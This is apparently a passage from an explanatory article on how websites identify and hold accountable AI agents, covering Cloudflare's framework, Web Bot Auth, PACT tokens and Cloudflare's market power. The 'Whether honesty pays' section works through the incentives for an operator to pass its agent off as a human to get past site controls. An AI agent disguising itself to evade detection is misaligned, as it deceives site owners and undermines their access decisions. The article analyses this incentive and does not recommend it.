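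Biometric Update's *Cloudflare, Tools for Humanity propose identity framework for AI agent access* describes Becker's example of Ezra, a personal assistant who runs errands for four clients. If one client uses her to guess passwords at a bank, the bank can only ban Ezra, which also shuts out the other three. A shop that receives a disputed order through Ezra can't prove which client authorised it.

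Becker answers with his Intermediation Principle, under which users and sites should keep their business relationship and their security responsibilities "regardless of intermediation" (quoted in Rijo, 2026, *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues*). Sites would choose from four levels of identification according to the risk. The examples in the table are illustrative.

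| Level | What the site can recognise | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The agent only | Reading a public room price |
| Session | One running copy of the agent | Slowing down a copy that sends too many requests |
| Account | The same user on later visits | Recognising a regular customer |
| Unique | The same person on every site | Opening a bank account |

The proposal also makes the agent's operator responsible for its users. When a site reports a user for abuse, the operator has to act, much as email providers do with spam reports. This could spare the operator's other customers from being blocked, but somebody has to decide what counts as abuse. A shop might report a customer just for returning too many purchases.

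Cloudflare already offers part of this in early access. Its software flags login and sign-up requests made by personal agents, and lets the site block a hashed user ID, a scrambled code that stands for one account. This should work well against customers who misuse their own accounts. It may not help Ezra's bank, because someone guessing passwords is trying to enter other people's accounts, and blocking those accounts would punish the victims. The bank needs the operator to tell it which of the agent's users is guessing.

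An earlier academic paper, *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025), proposes a way to show what an agent is authorised to do as well as identify it. The proposal would extend OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, the protocols behind many "sign in with" buttons. A user could give an agent a credential that shows whom it acts for and what it may do. In a dispute over an order, the shop could check whether the customer had authorised the agent to buy anything.

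Cloudflare also argues that sites will soon have no choice, because blocking agents "stops working when the majority of traffic is agentic". Becker told an audience that bots' share of traffic would rise from 51% to 99% "pretty quickly". But the 51% includes bots of every kind, and agents were a tiny share of the visitors in Packer's count. Rijo notes that Becker's post gives no figure for agents' current share. Most sites can still turn agents away without losing many visitors, so the better argument for the proposal is that it would be fairer to Ezra's other three clients.

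It might also match what people expect. In a poll of 2,026 American adults by the fraud-prevention firm SEON, 65% said they would hold the company behind an agent responsible for fraud. The website currently absorbs most of the cost, according to Biometric Update.

### Whether honesty pays

All these schemes need operators to identify their agents. Cloudflare says it wants a web in which honesty leads to more access, not less, but its recommended settings only partly achieve this. On sites without adverts, they allow agents, and a signed agent may avoid a CAPTCHA. On pages with adverts, they block agents that identify themselves, but an agent that passes for a person may get in.

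Cloudflare used to allow all bots it labeled "Verified" by default, but since July 2026 the site must also allow the bot's category. Even under the old rules, a bot could be worse off for identifying itself honestly, as apparently happened to Manus in the Davis test.

Whether it pays to hide depends on how often sites catch agents that do so. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a declared agent can open 80% of the pages its users want. An undeclared agent can open 90% until sites catch it, and 50% afterwards. If c is the probability that they catch it, the undeclared agent can expect to open this share of pages:

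0.9 × (1 − c) + 0.5 × c = 0.9 − 0.4c

This is more than 80% whenever c is below 25%, so an operator that cares only about access would hide its agent unless the chance of discovery was at least 25%.

A large company probably faces a higher risk than that, because researchers, journalists and competitors test its products. It also has a lot to lose if Cloudflare withdraws its verified status, as it did Perplexity's. The risk is much lower for a little-known agent that runs in its users' own browsers.

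Cloudflare could give agents more reason to identify themselves by catching more hidden agents or by persuading sites to admit more declared ones. Better detection alone would leave users with access to fewer pages. Becker says that agents need more access, because users will otherwise choose one that "doesn't follow the rules". That is hard to reconcile with a recommendation to block agents on every page with an advert, although payment might eventually resolve the conflict.

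### Small developers and private browsing

Anyone can create a key pair and sign requests, but a site also has to trust the signer. Agent Community's *Web Bot Auth, not for agents* supports signatures but objects to the programme Cloudflare has built around them. To join, developers have to apply, comply with Cloudflare's policy and reach a minimum volume of traffic. Cloudflare removes agents that become inactive. A student whose agent makes 40 visits a week may therefore never qualify, however well the agent behaves.

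Cloudflare says it is making verification more open and easier to understand. Its directory has more than 800 entries and receives about 50 applications a week. But Cloudflare also plans to require evidence that operators can hold their users accountable, which will be easier for companies with compliance departments to provide. In July, Cloudflare complained that search companies with mixed-purpose crawlers have an unfair advantage, and that this encourages newcomers to be evasive. An expensive verification process could also encourage evasion.

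A small developer can avoid the process by renting a browser from a company that signs requests on its behalf. The developer then depends on that company and on the conduct of its other customers, because a site may block all of them if one abuses it.

People who want to browse privately have a similar difficulty. Cloudflare concedes that trust passed along in this way may not reach beyond users who "can afford to be identifiable". Under the four levels of identification, a site can ask for nothing, but many site owners will be tempted to ask for more than they need. An identifier that stays the same everywhere could also let companies link a person's visits to different sites.

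World ID, a proof that its holder is human, is one credential that would satisfy the highest level. Its developer, Tools for Humanity, is promoting the proposal with Cloudflare and would benefit if more sites asked for such proof.

In June 2026, Cloudflare announced a more private option called Private Access Control Tokens (PACT), developed with Mozilla, Google, Microsoft and Shopify. A site with good evidence that a visitor is a real person could issue anonymous tokens, which the visitor's browser could present to other sites to show that a person is involved. The design is meant to prevent sites from using the tokens for tracking.

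An article from The Register, reposted by SoylentNews, points out that PACT would do nothing about other kinds of tracking, such as browser fingerprinting. It also warns that the tokens could become a new access barrier, depending on who can issue them and on what evidence. Cloudflare's announcement didn't make either clear. Someone who avoids accounts and deletes cookies might struggle to convince any issuer, and so might see more CAPTCHAs.

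### How much power Cloudflare gains

Cloudflare decides which category a bot belongs to, which bots to verify and which settings to recommend. It also runs payment schemes and, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google And Shopify Back Cloudflare’s AI Bot Gatekeeping Initiative*, increasingly provides infrastructure for agents. It can therefore earn money both from agents and from the sites that block them.

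Cloudflare used this position in negotiations with search companies in 2026. In July, it said that from 15 September, sites blocking AI training would also block Googlebot, Applebot and Bingbot, because those crawlers serve both search and training. After talks with the companies, it created an "Accountable" label for operators that met four conditions or promised to meet them by a stated date. One condition is that sites can refuse training without losing search ranking. Apple, Google and Microsoft received the label, so their crawlers can still access sites that disallow training, but only for search.

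Cloudflare probably obtained promises that an individual website owner couldn't have, but it also gave the companies a lot of time to keep them. Search Engine Journal reports that Microsoft doesn't expect to support a no-training instruction in robots.txt until early 2027, and that owners have to use a tag on their pages until then. A small developer with an unfinished product would have less bargaining power.

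Site owners have the final say because they can change Cloudflare's recommended settings. Web Bot Auth doesn't belong to Cloudflare either, and its competitors check the same signatures. But the owner of a small site is unlikely to assess 800 bots and will probably accept Cloudflare's judgement. Developers therefore need to be able to see why Cloudflare rejected or removed an agent and to appeal to someone independent.

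### Standards still in draft

Web Bot Auth is still a draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops the internet's technical standards. AWS warns that its implementation may change with the draft. The IETF is also working on a standard for AI preferences, which would let sites state how AI companies may use their content. That standard wouldn't cover what an agent may click, which permission manifests are meant to specify.

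Cloudflare's November proposal is at an earlier stage. Cloudflare and Tools for Humanity are setting up a working group to bring specific problems to the IETF. They have given no timetable, and Rijo reports that the coalition hasn't named its members. PACT had no release date when Cloudflare announced it.

The proposal also deals mainly with agents on remote servers, where many users share one operator. An agent on the user's own computer usually has one user, whom the site may already recognise. The site has difficulty telling whether that user or the agent is clicking, and a signature helps only if the agent's developer chooses to add one.
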